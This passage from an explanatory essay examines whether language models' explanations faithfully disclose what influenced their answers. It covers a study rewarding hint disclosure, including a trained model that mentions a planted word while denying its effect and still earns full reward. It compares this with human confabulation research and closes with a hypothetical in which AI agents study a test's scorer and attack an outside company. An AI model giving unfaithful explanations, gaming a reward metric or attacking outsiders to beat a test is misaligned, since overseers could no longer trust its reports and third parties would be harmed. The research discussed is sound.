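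The researchers turned this into a reward. They inserted either a single word or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A," into thousands of questions. They recorded whether each insertion changed the model's answer, then had the model explain its answer. The model received a reward of 1 if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. The Frogger program, by contrast, had learned to produce the explanations a human player would give.

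They measured success by the correlation between whether an insertion changed the model's answer and whether the model mentioned it. The correlation is 1 if the model mentions exactly the insertions that changed its answers. If 50 of 100 insertions changed the answer, and the model mentions 40 of those and 10 of the others, the correlation is 0.6. A model can't raise its score by mentioning everything, because its mentions would no longer distinguish the influential insertions from the others.

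| Insertion | Model | Before training | After training | After training, on new types of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Llama | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
| Opinion | Qwen | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 |
| Single word | Llama | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 |
| Single word | Qwen | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 |

Training clearly changed what the models disclosed. When the insertion was an opinion, the change carried over to new types of question in Qwen and partly in Llama, but when it was a single word, the change carried over in neither. Training on one kind of insertion also helped little with the other, so a model that has learned to disclose a teacher's influence may still fail to disclose other influences.

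Cheah and colleagues also trained the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models got better at this on familiar types of question but still didn't mention the insertion when they explained their answers, which suggests that detecting an influence and disclosing it are separate skills.

The researchers determined which insertions influenced the models' answers only once, before training began. During training, some insertions that used to sway a model may have stopped doing so, and others may have started to. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from the models' answers drifting towards the old records.

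The reward also counts a mention even if the model doesn't admit to any influence. One question asked what Remy, who was in a hurry to give directions, would want to do next. Inserting the odd word "tutorially" into one of the options made a trained model switch to the answer that Remy would make sure the directions were accurate. The model then explained that Remy would want to be brief, without worrying about whether the directions were accurate or organized in a "tutorially" fashion. This explanation contradicts the model's answer and leaves out the word's effect, but it earned the full reward.

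If a company trained its robot this way, the robot might mention the dog's pulling whenever the pulling affected its decision, which would be a real improvement. The company would still have to read the explanations, because the robot could mention the pulling but deny that it mattered.

### People also misreport their reasons

In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly all denied that it had affected them.

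In 2005, Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. As Rastogi notes, at most 26% noticed the swap. The others explained a choice they had not made, and some praised details that only the rejected face had.

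Why hold a machine to a standard that people don't meet? When a dog walker says he dropped the leash to save a woman, we accept his explanation without testing whether he would have dropped it if she hadn't been there.

The comparison does show that a human explanation doesn't give us direct access to the real cause. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often work out a likely reason from common knowledge, just as an onlooker would. The experiment with substitute explanations suggests that language models mostly do something similar, with a little extra information about themselves. Neither result shows that such explanations are usually wrong. Shoppers choosing between identical stockings had no good reason to find, but when a woman is in front of a van, the reason is obvious. The evidence on models calls for the same caution, since many of the planted hints are as contrived as the choice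 between identical stockings.

But we don't rely only on what people say about themselves, at least when much is at stake. Courts hear other witnesses, and air accident investigators read the flight recorder even if the pilot survives. We also know a lot about why people usually act as they do. An employer who hears that a dog walker dropped the leash to save someone can draw on a lifetime of watching people respond to danger. Nobody has comparable experience with a robot, which might drop the leash because of a shadow or an odd word in its instructions.

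A person's explanation is also partly a promise. If the dog walker says that people come before dogs, his employer can hold him to it, and he will probably remember saying it the next time. GPT-5.2 gave a principle as its reason, then made a choice that contradicted it when the groups were swapped. A model that answers each question separately has no earlier statement to follow unless its designers store one.

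The most practical difference is that a machine's decision can be repeated. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare many shoppers because they couldn't send one shopper back to the table with no memory of the first visit. Rastogi did the equivalent with every item. A company that can check a machine's explanation this way at modest cost should do so, even though nobody can do the same for a person. Human fallibility is a reason to expect less of a machine's explanation taken alone, but it doesn't excuse the company from producing better evidence.

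### Motives inferred from what agents wrote

Investigators may also have to infer a machine's motives from its writing after it has caused real harm. Suppose a group of AI agents taking a cybersecurity test attack an outside company, and investigators find messages in which the agents discuss how the test's scorer works. They might conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, rather than to steal the answers. Records of who did what can establish that the agents took part, even if everything they wrote about their reasons was false. The conclusion about motive depends much more on whether their writing was faithful. Messages that other agents acted on are probably better evidence than an answer written for an investigator, but they can still leave out an influence, as the models in the hint experiments did. The basic test would be to repeat the exercise in a sealed simulation,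 tell the agents exactly how the scorer works, and see whether they still attack.
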